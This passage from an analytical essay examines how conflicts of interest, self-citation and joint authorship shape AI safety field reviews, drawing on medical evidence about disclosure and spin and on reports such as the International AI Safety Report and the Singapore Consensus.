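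The case for mechanistic researchers rests more on how they work than on any single statement. Much of their important work first appeared in forum posts and company reports, so a review limited to peer-reviewed papers would miss it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, as saying that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months. Saphra and Wiegreffe also acknowledge that mechanistic researchers more often test their explanations by intervening on the model, and credit them with making interpretability popular.

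Researchers can reasonably publish on a forum for speed, but that doesn't justify ignoring older papers. Transformer also reports that safety researchers who didn't publish in academic venues gave AI professor David Krueger answers such as "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." A reviewer who gathers papers by asking such researchers is likely to find few by outsiders.

The two sides have since moved closer. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many NLP researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label, partly because it attracted students and grants. In 2025 BlackboxNLP hosted a shared task based on a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, according to a reference in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025).

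The best example of a joint review is *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote. It traces the field back to the 1980s and earlier, and connects sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. It describes scattered communities converging under one term, a gentler account than Saphra's two years before. It also lists the topics that it covers only briefly, including one that it calls "arguably mechanistic". The overview of methods colors citations by whether the work was formally published. This is a good way to handle the dispute over venues, because the review can include forum posts and still show readers which papers have passed peer review.

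### Which complaints counting could settle

Saphra and Wiegreffe support the charge of neglect with examples and social media posts, but a citation count could test it. The count would measure what share of the interpretability references in mechanistic papers from 2021 to 2023 went to NLP papers, and compare it with the same share in papers by people from neither community. If the mechanistic papers gave NLP 10% and the outsiders gave it 30%, the odds ratio would be about 0.26, which would be strong evidence of neglect. A second count should measure how often NLP papers cited mechanistic work, including forum posts.

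Deciding who belongs to which community is the hard part. Saphra and Wiegreffe go by the lead authors' networks and backgrounds, and one researcher they quote suspected that "mechanistic" mainly describes "the authors' social network". If analysts define the communities by who knows whom, a finding that the communities don't cite each other will partly reflect that definition. Sorting authors by where they published their first interpretability paper would be safer. Sorting papers by the word "mechanistic" would be worse, because so many NLP researchers have adopted it.

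Readers can check some complaints about overlooked work by comparing dates. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their language-model reading lists in 2021 or 2022. They also say that Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Counting citations cannot settle whether a later result merely repeats an earlier one. Before mechanistic interpretability researchers entered the field, NLP researchers had described individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier words. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this went beyond the earlier work but still see the mechanistic program as a direct continuation of their own field. Someone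 could agree with them about every date and citation and still think the 2022 result deserved most of the attention it got.

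## Disclosure and the evidence from medicine

Citation counts can show that reviewers neglect a rival community, but not whether reviewers' ties affect their conclusions. Nobody seems to have tested for such an effect in reviews of AI safety. Medical researchers have compared reviewers' ties with their conclusions since at least the 1990s, because doctors use reviews to decide what to prescribe.

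### Industry money and favorable conclusions

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Assessors rated the quality of the reviews and classified their conclusions without knowing who had written them. Barnes and Bero then checked which authors had taken money from the tobacco industry or joined in activities that it sponsored. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

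After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found an odds ratio of 88 between industry ties and the conclusion that passive smoking is harmless. Odds ratios become very large when one share is close to 100%. When the percentages are compared, authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. None of the other factors predicted it, so choosing only high-quality, peer-reviewed articles would not have protected readers.

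The tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, so the study can't show that money changed anyone's mind. But a reader can decide how far to trust one of these reviews without knowing whether it did.

Tobacco is an extreme case, and drug reviews are probably a better guide to ordinary industry funding. *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, Cochrane, 2019) combined ten studies of this question, covering 995 systematic reviews of drugs and 15 of medical devices. A systematic review follows a method, stated in advance, for finding, including and judging studies, so that others can repeat it. Some of these reviews had company funding or authors who worked with a company, for example as consultants.

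Across 411 reviews, those with financial ties reached favorable conclusions 1.98 times as often as those without (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11). Reviews with ties also tended to use weaker methods, but their results did not clearly differ from those of other reviews. In one study of 124 reviews, those with ties reported statistically favorable results 0.84 times as often (interval 0.62 to 1.14).

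If that is right, reviewers with industry ties get much the same results as other reviewers but describe them more favorably. The evidence on results is thin, though, and Hansen and colleagues call the question uncertain. They also rated eight of the ten studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because the reviews with and without ties may have differed in other ways. Two studies that compared matched reviews reduce this concern, since they found a similar pattern in the conclusions.

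Some evidence points the other way. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports that had measured spin, the practice of reporting results so that they look better than they are. It found that industry-funded studies were about as likely as others to contain spin (a ratio of 1.08, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.34). Its sample included clinical trials as well as reviews, which may explain part of the disagreement with Hansen and colleagues. Bero had also co-written the tobacco study, so the result did not suit Bero's earlier work.

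Reviewers' conclusions can be associated with their profession as well as their financial ties. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* compares 59 conclusions by the corresponding author's profession. Clinicians favored screening in 12 of 19 cases (63%), and other authors, mostly from public health and epidemiology, did so in 13 of 40 (32%). Clinicians may know more about the benefits, or they may find it hard to doubt a service their own profession provides.

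The same data show why a missing statement matters. Conclusions were favorable in 6 of 8 cases where the authors declared a financial interest, 10 of 32 where they declared that they had none, and 9 of 19 where they made no statement. The rate for the last group falls between the other two, as we would expect if some of its authors had undeclared interests, but the eight cases with a declared interest are too few to support a strong conclusion.

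### Reviewers who include their own studies

The closest medical parallel to self-citation comes from psychotherapy, where researchers often review treatments that they have tested themselves. *Conflicts of interest and spin in reviews of psychological therapies* (Lieb, von der Osten-Sacken and colleagues, 2016) examined 95 systematic reviews from 2010 to 2013. In 34 of them, the reviewers included a total of 86 of their own studies, and they disclosed this for two of those studies.

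Lieb and a co-author then read anonymized copies of all 95 reviews and looked for spin, which they defined as a conclusion that did not match the review's own results. They found it in 27. The odds of spin were 2.08 times as high in reviews that included the reviewers' own studies. Given the published totals, this implies spin in 13 of those 34 reviews (38%) and 14 of the other 61 (23%).

This difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 5.18. But the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. Researchers would need about 140 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

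Lieb and colleagues also looked for allegiance, meaning that reviewers favored a therapy they had studied. They found it in 15 reviews, none of which disclosed it. Judging by the numbers, 7 of those 15 reviews contained spin, as did 20 of the other 80, a difference that again was not statistically significant.

The one significant association was that reviews favoring psychological therapy over drugs were much more likely to contain spin (odds ratio 8.31). This is partly built into the comparison, because a reviewer who overstates the case for therapy will usually conclude in its favor.

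The reviewers may not have meant to hide their interests. *Concerning study says psychotherapy research has a problem with undeclared researcher bias* (Fradera, 2017) reports that four in five of the journals asked authors about financial interests but only a third asked about other kinds. Lieb's team suspected that many researchers did not realize they should declare non-financial interests. The team described its own members' training as therapists at the end of its paper.

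### What carries over to AI safety

A drug company sells the drug under review, whereas a frontier lab sells a model that methods such as debate and interpretability are supposed to make safe enough to release. The lab benefits financially if people believe that these methods are adequate or soon will be. The medical evidence on industry money therefore applies most directly to how reassuring a company's review is. The evidence on allegiance is a better guide to which research program gets the most pages.

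Lieb's team explained that allegiance persists because a psychotherapist who has trained in one method for years can't easily switch, while a drug researcher who loses faith in one drug can move to another. AI safety researchers are somewhere in between. Google DeepMind's interpretability team could give sparse autoencoders lower priority and stay in interpretability, but a researcher who came to doubt interpretability as a whole would have to give up much more.

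Reviewers in AI safety normally judge their own work. Shah and colleagues, for example, discuss the 2024 debate study that their co-author Zachary Kenton led, although they report its disappointing main result rather than spinning it.

Medicine has a partial remedy in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews that asks authors to declare their interests and explain how they managed them. It gives the example of a reviewer who wrote one of the included studies and therefore took no part in judging that study's risk of bias. The Google DeepMind team could have done the same for most of its self-citations, because those papers each share only one author with the thirty-author agenda, but whoever judged them instead would still have been a colleague at the same company.

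In medicine, trials of a treatment for depression can measure patients' symptoms in the same way, so reviewers can pool the results, and anyone can compare the pooled figure with the conclusion. AI safety researchers also have no agreed measure of whether a method will keep a future system from doing harm. Only a handful of experiments test debate, and they use different tasks, judges and debaters, so pooling their results would not mean much. Hansen and colleagues found that ties in medicine seemed to affect reviews' conclusions and not their numbers. This pattern is more worrying for AI safety, where a field review consists mostly of conclusions.

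Lieb's test for spin can still work within a single document. Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that techniques from interpretability and two other areas "can enhance the effectiveness of these mitigations", but in the body they rate most interpretability techniques as giving only low confidence. A strict assessor might mark that as mild spin, while a lenient one would reply that "can" describes a hope for later and that Shah and colleagues call their whole approach exploratory. Two assessors who did not know where a review's authors worked could settle such cases, using the same procedure for every review.

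Comparing conclusions across reviews would be harder. Suppose 30% of reviewers without ties recommend debate, compared with 60% of reviewers with ties. Researchers would need about 40 reviews of each kind to have a good chance of detecting this difference, and 80 independent reviews of debate would be hard to find.

### What readers do with a disclosure

Disclosure is the most common response to competing interests. It assumes that readers who know about a tie will allow for it. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested that assumption on real papers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*.

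Editors sent 1,480 manuscripts out for review between 2014 and 2018. For each manuscript, the trial's software randomly chose whether the first reviewer saw the authors' disclosures, then alternated for each later reviewer. John and colleagues could therefore compare scores for the same paper from reviewers who had seen the disclosures and reviewers who had not. The journal hides authors' names from reviewers, so they could not guess at ties from a familiar name. The editors did not know about the trial.

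Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74 on a five-point scale, and those who did not gave 2.70. When authors had something to declare, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, and the confidence interval for the difference between them ran from −0.05 to 0.26. Disclosure therefore went with slightly higher scores, if anything, and the interval rules out all but a tiny penalty. The source of the money, whether a company, a government or another funder, made no difference.

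The reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked them what score they would have given in the other arm of the trial, they named almost exactly the score they had given.

A university announcement of the trial, *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review (UCSF, 2019)*, attributes the result to a lack of guidance about how conflicts should affect a reviewer's evaluation. But some reviewers may have had a better reason to ignore the disclosures, since they had the full manuscript and could judge the methods themselves. A newcomer reading a review of AI safety research usually can't do that, so they need the disclosure more but have no better idea how to use it.

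Suppose a reader thinks a safety method is as likely to work as not. Suppose also that reviewers without ties endorse 60% of the methods that work and 15% of those that don't, while reviewers with ties endorse 90% and 45%. Reviewers with ties then endorse methods 1.8 times as often overall, which is close to the ratio that Hansen and colleagues found.

| Verdict | Reader's confidence that the method works, if reviewers have no ties | If reviewers have ties |
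| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers endorse the method | 80% | 67% |
| Reviewers reject the method | 32% | 15% |

Praise from reviewers with ties should count for less and their criticism for more. By this reasoning, the weak results that Shah and colleagues report for debate are better evidence than their recommendation of it. Deciding how much to adjust requires a rough estimate of how generous such reviewers are, which nobody has measured for AI safety.

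The trial also could not test whether requiring disclosure has the benefit of discouraging some researchers from accepting money. All the authors had to fill in the disclosure form, whether or not reviewers saw it, so any such effect would have been the same in both arms.

### What disclosure does to the person who makes it

Disclosure may also change what a person with a conflict of interest writes. In a dissertation, Daylian Cain describes an experiment on this, run with George Loewenstein and Don Moore. In it, 147 students played either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars closely, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

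The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when estimators were accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more when estimators guessed high suggested $20.16 if their conflict was secret and $24.16 if the estimators knew about it. Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, from $3.68 to $7.68 above what advisers with no conflict suggested.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. When the estimators knew about the conflict, they earned less and the advisers earned more.

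The two main explanations are that advisers exaggerate to cancel out an expected discount, and that they feel entitled to be less careful because the other person has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) replicated the main result with house prices and tested both explanations. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back for fear of looking biased. Participants also judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it.

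Sunita Sah later replicated the house-price study, and advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict of interest. Disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised, though those people were financially worse off with disclosure when the two studies were pooled. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect on advisers than for the effect on the people they advised. Sah was not an outsider, having already worked with Cain and Loewenstein on disclosure.

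Other experiments, including some of Sah's own, have supported disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments make dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. Their audience later learned the true value and could see that they had lied. In another, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to pay a penalty if the investor asked for one. Real advisers can usually say, often truthfully, that they believed what they wrote.

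This describes most people who write reviews of AI safety well, so if Cain and Banker are right, disclosure will do less for those reviews than the favorable experiments suggest. But Cain and Banker are defending Cain's own experiments against rival ones, and they state at the end of their article that they had no conflicts of interest to disclose. Careful readers can see the tie, because the text names Cain as one of the original experimenters, but it would still be a strong candidate for undisclosed allegiance under Lieb's definition.

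In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to worry about their reputations, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse. Published reviewers have more reputation at stake than anonymous students, which might be expected to restrain them. Deck and Tracy also suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Reviewers compete for readers only loosely, since most newcomers to a field read whichever review their course assigns.

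Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow bad advice, though this probably matters less for written reviews. In an experiment with dice, 52% of participants took bad advice when the adviser's conflict was secret, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Participants who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people followed bad advice less often if they could decide in private or had time to think, and someone reading a paper alone has both privacy and time.

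In one of the same group's studies, people gave less weight to an adviser with a conflict of interest when they also heard from one without. This seemed to work only if both pieces of advice came at once and were accurately labelled, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Someone who reads Google DeepMind's agenda beside Arb Research's list has two opinions at once, but neither is clearly biased, and Arb Research has not claimed to be free of bias.

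Cain and Banker worry that institutions will rely on disclosure and stop trying to reduce the conflicts themselves. Graham and colleagues (2025) call for researchers to evaluate policies other than disclosure. *Conflict of Interest Review (Cochrane, 2019)* describes a policy that already goes further, requiring authors to declare their interests and barring some people with commercial ties from taking part. A similar rule in AI safety would leave Google DeepMind's agenda with no authors, so it would suit only surveys that claim to cover the whole field.

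### What AI safety reviews disclose

The table covers five field reviews from 2025 and 2026. The last column gives a tie that could matter to a reader, and its source.

| Field review | Employer | Funder | A relevant tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Google DeepMind | No outside funder named | Kenton led a debate study that the agenda assesses (reference list) |
| Arb Research, 2025 | Arb Research, a consultancy | Coefficient Giving, named at the top | The foundation also funds several of the programs listed (the list itself) |
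| Ji and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly Peking University | None named in the 2024 preprint | Anca Dragan, who later signed Google DeepMind's agenda, commented on a draft (the survey's acknowledgments) |
| Hendrycks, 2025 | Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy supports the center, according to Arb Research | Adviser to xAI (Arb Research's list) |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Many institutions, none of them a frontier lab | The UK government commissioned the report | The chair founded LawZero, which aims to develop safer AI (the chair's listed affiliations) |

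Employers are the easiest item to find, but even this information is incomplete in Google DeepMind's author line. For Vladimir Mikulik, it gives only a note that the work was done while at the company, so a reader can't learn from it whether Mikulik has since joined a competitor.

An author's affiliation shows who employs them but not whether they own shares, and staff at AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a university and keeps the shares still has a financial stake in the lab, but will appear on their next survey as an academic.

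Authors would have to report this on the standard medical disclosure form. The version that John and colleagues used asks about grants, consulting fees, employment, patents and shares or options over the past 36 months. The form would add most to surveys by academics and nonprofit staff, whose title pages reveal the least about where their money comes from. It would add little to a company's research agenda, since all thirty authors would give the same obvious answer.

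A financial disclosure form would not reveal allegiance, and a general question about other interests might not either. Fradera notes that only four of the psychotherapy researchers disclosed such information even when the journal had asked. A narrower question would be harder to overlook. Authors could say which programs they have worked on and mark their own papers in the reference list, as some reviewers already mark papers that have not passed peer review. Software could do most of the marking by matching the review's authors to the names in its reference list.

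## Reviews written by many institutions

An author who discloses an interest still controls the text. Another safeguard is for people with different employers to write the review together, since they have less reason to protect one another's programs. Three recent field reviews take this approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 34 writers from nearly 30 institutions, including its chair, Yoshua Bengio. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research topics that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) covers a single research program and has 29 authors from frontier labs, universities and nonprofits.

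### Who drafts and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a statement of principles and procedures, sets the rules for the international report. The Chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. The rules covered only the first report, and the government planned to review them before any later one. In July 2025 they were still on the government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, which also announced the second report.

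In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give the writers joint discretion over the content but give the Chair "ultimate responsibility". This does not make clear whose view would prevail if the Chair and a writer disagreed, whereas the 2024 rules gave the Chair the final say.

Subject experts comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the government-nominated panel, a group of senior advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil society organizations. The writers use the comments "where appropriate", so nobody outside the team can insist on a change. Five of the 30 civil society organizations also employ one of the writers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Comments from these five may be good, but they are not fully independent.

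A planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft of the Singapore Consensus and sent it to everyone attending the conference. Song and colleagues based the draft on the first International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other documents, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The committee members came from only five institutions, with two each from Berkeley, Tsinghua University and Mila.

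Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its steering committee had 14 members, including all eight from the earlier committee. One of the six new members, Chris Meserole, came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that frontier labs founded.

Sharkey, who works at the nonprofit Apollo Research, managed *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, coordinating the other authors and combining their views "where necessary". The other authors wrote first versions of various sections and commented on drafts. A second Apollo author did much of the work on the final manuscript. The paper's contribution statement doesn't include how Apollo picked the contributors.

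### Dissent and declared interests

The 2024 rules allow members of the international report's advisory panel to have a continuing objection printed in a footnote or an appendix, but give writers and outside reviewers no such right. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no appendix of dissenting views.

Under the same rules, a review should explain where experts disagree and why. Bengio and colleagues do this well for loss of control, the possibility that AI systems permanently escape human control. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. They also list the weaknesses of interpretability and formal verification, but on the disagreement itself they write only that there is "significant debate among experts" about how promising the methods are. A foundation choosing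 between the two would also want to know who is optimistic and why.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed giving an advisory council much more power over a planned UN report. The council could change the wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, and would approve the final text by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds. On a council of about 33 members, the size of the international report's panel, 22 would have to support a change. This could stop a chair from imposing a personal view, but it would also let governments bargain over the wording of scientific claims, which is probably worse for a report meant to summarize evidence.

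Song and colleagues kept "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They do report that experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control, mainly by quoting the first international report, but their method makes disagreement about research topics hard to see. If a third of the participants thought a topic worthless, it might stay in the document or drop out depending on whether they pressed the point, and readers wouldn't know about the disagreement either way. Sharkey and colleagues rely on a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author, so readers can't tell which of the 29 agree with a given sentence.

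The 2024 rules also call for transparency about "the interests of those contributing". The 2026 international report lists the contributors' affiliations, but its table of contents has no section on interests. It is more open about its sources, marking references to company work with an asterisk, including those to all 12 company safety frameworks that it compares.

The Singapore documents also list affiliations, usually one for each person. The 2025 edition listed Dan Hendrycks under xAI and Max Tegmark under MIT. The 2026 edition listed Hendrycks under the Center for AI Safety and Tegmark under the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Each edition therefore shows only one of the two affiliations listed for each man. Sharkey and colleagues give their affiliations and name their funder, Schmidt Sciences, which also commented on drafts.

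### Why self-citation rates mislead

Adding institutions to a review raises its institutional self-citation rate even if no author favors their own institution's work. Suppose 15 institutions write a review, and each has written a different 2% of the eligible papers. Together they have written 30% of those papers, so a neutral list of 300 references will contain about 90 institutional self-citations. If a single lab that had written 2% of the papers cited itself 90 times in a list of that length, it would be citing itself 15 times as often as expected.

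A concentration index can tell these reviews apart. Economists use the same calculation to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

*Concentration index = the sum, over all the institutions behind the review, of (the institution's self-citations ÷ all the review's institutional self-citations)²*

In the neutral review, each of the 15 institutions has 6 of the 90 self-citations, or one-fifteenth, so the index is 15 × (1/15)², or about 0.07. In the single lab's review, one institution has all 90, so the index is 1.0. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally cited institutions that would produce the same index, which is 15 for the first review and one for the second.

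Readers need both the index and the odds ratio, which compares a group's share of the references with its baseline share. The table shows why, using imaginary reviews with 300 references each.

| Review | Self-citations | Expected from a neutral reviewer | Odds ratio | Concentration index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 institutions, 6 self-citations each | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| One lab | 90 | 6 | 21 | 1.0 |
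| 15 institutions, one with 48 and the others with 3 each | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 15 institutions, 12 self-citations each | 180 | 90 | 3.5 | 0.07 |

When one partner accounts for 48 of the 90 self-citations, the index rises but the group's rate and odds ratio stay the same. The index does not detect mutual favors. If all 15 partners tolerate one another's self-citations and each ends up with 12 instead of 6, the odds ratio changes but the index stays at 0.07.

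A high index can also arise without bias. If the partner with 48 references wrote most of the group's papers, a neutral reviewer would have produced the same imbalance. The index for the reference list should therefore be compared with the index for the eligible papers. Joint papers also lower the group's share of the literature. If each of the group's papers had authors from exactly two of the 15 institutions, the group would account for 15% of the literature instead of 30%, and the neutral list would contain about 45 self-citations.

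The same formula can measure how evenly authors are spread across institutions. If each independent writer counts as a separate institution, the index is about 0.04 for the 2026 international report's writers and 0.09 for *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The 2025 Singapore Consensus looks much broader than its drafting committee because it had more than 100 participants, but the committee's index is 0.22. Author lists can also exaggerate how widely influence was spread. The two people who did the most to shape the final text of *Open Problems* both work at Apollo, so the index for those two is 1.0.

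### What joint authorship leaves in place

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 18 author affiliations but one funder, so its concentration index would be 1.0 if calculated by funder instead of employer. A shared funder matters most when it also supports the authors' other work. For example, a review by fifteen nonprofits that all depended on Coefficient Giving would score 0.07 by employer but 1.0 by funder.

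The authors may also share an outlook, partly because the same people keep writing these reviews. Stephen Casper contributed to all three while he was an AI safety researcher at MIT, and was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Kwan Yee Ng, of Beijing-based Concordia AI, has worked on the Peking University survey, the international report and both Singapore documents. Bengio chairs the international report and has sat on both Singapore committees. Three other members of the 2026 Singapore committee, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers to the international report.

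The documents also draw on one another. The Singapore Consensus (Song et al., 2025) takes its structure partly from the first international report, and the 2026 international report cites the Singapore Consensus on safeguards and risk management. A minister who finds the same point in both might count it as two independent confirmations, although the two may be only partly independent.

The overlap doesn't mean that everyone involved agrees. Sayash Kapoor, one of the international report's writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the comparison of AI ethics and AI safety papers, is also one of the writers. Their presence is better evidence of a range of views than the number of institutions, since 30 institutions could send 30 people with the same opinions.

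Joint authors can also settle their differences by giving each person's program an entry. The 2025 Singapore Consensus contains several entries on work by members of its planning committee. One covers "guaranteed safety by design", which aims to build AI systems that provably meet a specification, and cites a 2024 paper whose authors include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. Another program, nested scalable oversight, uses a chain of AI systems in which each one supervises a slightly more capable one. The Singapore Consensus recommends research on it in two places, and in the first credits it to "an MIT group". Tegmark, a committee member and one of the writing coordinators, belongs to that group, and its paper came out in the same month as the conference. The Singapore Consensus warns that debate, an older and better-known method of oversight, might not work for superhuman systems, but includes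 no similar warning beside nested oversight.

All of this is consistent with a fair committee, because people who organize a conference on safety research tend to do a lot of it. But readers can see the pattern only by recognizing names in the reference list. A participants' list or an institutional index would not show it.

Agreement is also easier to reach on a long list than on a short one. Song and colleagues recommend further work on nearly every topic they cover and do not rank the topics, so advocates of different programs don't have to argue over priorities. A foundation with money for two programs would get little help in choosing them. The 2026 edition is more selective and identifies three areas as critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. Each area is still broad enough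 to include many competing programs.

### Yoshua Bengio and non-agentic AI

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing what he calls "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would predict and explain things without pursuing goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that an agent's next action would break a safety rule and blocking the action if the risk was too high. LawZero would benefit if governments came to regard agents as too dangerous and non-agentic systems as the remedy. Bengio, who has the final say on the international report, therefore has a stake in how it describes this research program.

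The 2026 edition covers the approach in two sentences in its discussion of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers are exploring how to separate agency from the ability to predict, in order to build systems that are "trustworthy by design", and that such systems could provide an extra layer of oversight for AI agents. They give one reference and name neither LawZero nor Scientist AI. Their table of 17 technical safeguards does not include the approach.

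The two sentences are a very small part of the report, but they take up about 46 of the roughly 270 words in the passage on mitigating loss of control, more than interpretability or scalable oversight gets there. Their wording is also slightly generous. The second sentence describes the alternative guardrails as "less reliable", and neither sentence mentions a limitation, although the table gives one for each of its 17 safeguards and the same passage describes AI control as "nascent". A disinterested reviewer might have written the same two sentences, but would probably have added a third about what could go wrong.

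The 2025 Singapore Consensus treats the approach more favorably. Song and colleagues mention "Scientist AI" and write that certain approaches "could guarantee that unsafe actions will be identified". The only source they cite for this is a 2025 paper with Bengio as lead author. Bengio was one of eight people on the drafting committee, and so had less formal power over this document than over the international report. If Bengio had used the position of Chair to promote LawZero's program, the international report should be the more favorable of the two. The difference also has an innocent explanation, since untested proposals fit more naturally in a research agenda than in a summary of evidence.

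The international report lists LawZero beside Bengio's name on the contributors' page and under the foreword. It doesn't explain why this tie matters, so a reader has to know already what LawZero does. Both Singapore documents list only Mila as Bengio's affiliation. In 2025 there was no LawZero affiliation to list, because LawZero had not yet launched at the time of the conference. It had launched by 2026, and that edition's contributors' list gives LawZero as Sam Ramadori's affiliation.

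Bengio's stake could affect more than those two sentences. Bengio and colleagues warn in several chapters that AI agents can do harm before anyone can intervene, and a reader who accepts this has more reason to want a non-agentic alternative. But many researchers with no connection to LawZero give the same warning, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on who chairs the report. The tie would matter more if the writers had left out evidence that agents are easier to control than people fear. However, they report that current systems can't operate alone for long periods or reliably copy themselves, which weakens the case for alarm.

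### Objections to what the reviews cover

Roytburg and Miller's complaint that the international report neglects bias was unfair to the first edition but fits the second. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio defends the narrower scope, arguing that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and that the UN's scientific panel on AI would complement the report.

The defense looks better now than it did in February 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's July findings cover seven domains, including human rights, the environment, and child safety. Xinhua does not name privacy or copyright, which the international report also dropped, among those domains.

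However, Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, whose press release warned of essentially the same "evidence dilemma" as the international report. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, has a very different background, so the UN report is far from a copy, but it is a weaker check on the international report than it would have been with two new chairs.

A second objection, raised partly by the reviews' own authors, is that the reviews put too much faith in technical methods. In 2025 Song and colleagues gave societal resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand AI failures and misuse, a single paragraph at the end of the document. They had already cautioned that technical solutions were "necessary but not sufficient", and had excluded policy research from their scope. A year later, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues made it one of the document's four main parts, because a growing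 number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, those incidents happened for lack of incentives to use the research, and a list of research priorities can do little to change that.

Members of the international report's panel have a duty to promote its findings, which gives them some reason not to ask for a dissenting footnote and may make them less likely to raise objections of this kind. According to the notice of members on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages, they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

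Sharkey and colleagues include objections to their own field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Critics argue that interpretability researchers have not produced tools that beat simpler methods, and often don't make the comparison. A deeper criticism is that people who want safe or fair AI systems have started to treat interpretability as the problem to solve, when it is only one possible solution. Sharkey and colleagues reply that a tool may be worth having if it comes close to the alternatives and offers some extra understanding. This is reasonable for a young field, but they don't say how many years of failing to beat the alternatives would change their minds.

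One of the critical papers that Sharkey and colleagues cite is by Casper, who is also one of the review's 29 authors. Joint authorship worked as it should here, because a critic helped write the review instead of objecting to it afterward. In the same passage, they warn that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest, and five of the review's own authors are at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As an example of how others can misuse the field's results, they quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told a UK parliamentary committee in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false.

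## Search rules, outside readers and corrections

Co-authors from different institutions can only argue about papers that one of them has found. Reviewers can also limit bias by setting rules for the search and asking outsiders to check the draft. Arb Research did both for its 2025 list. Shallow Review's *Methodology*, a page on the list's website, explains how, including what went wrong, so readers can see where bias could enter at each step.

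### From 3,300 links to 800

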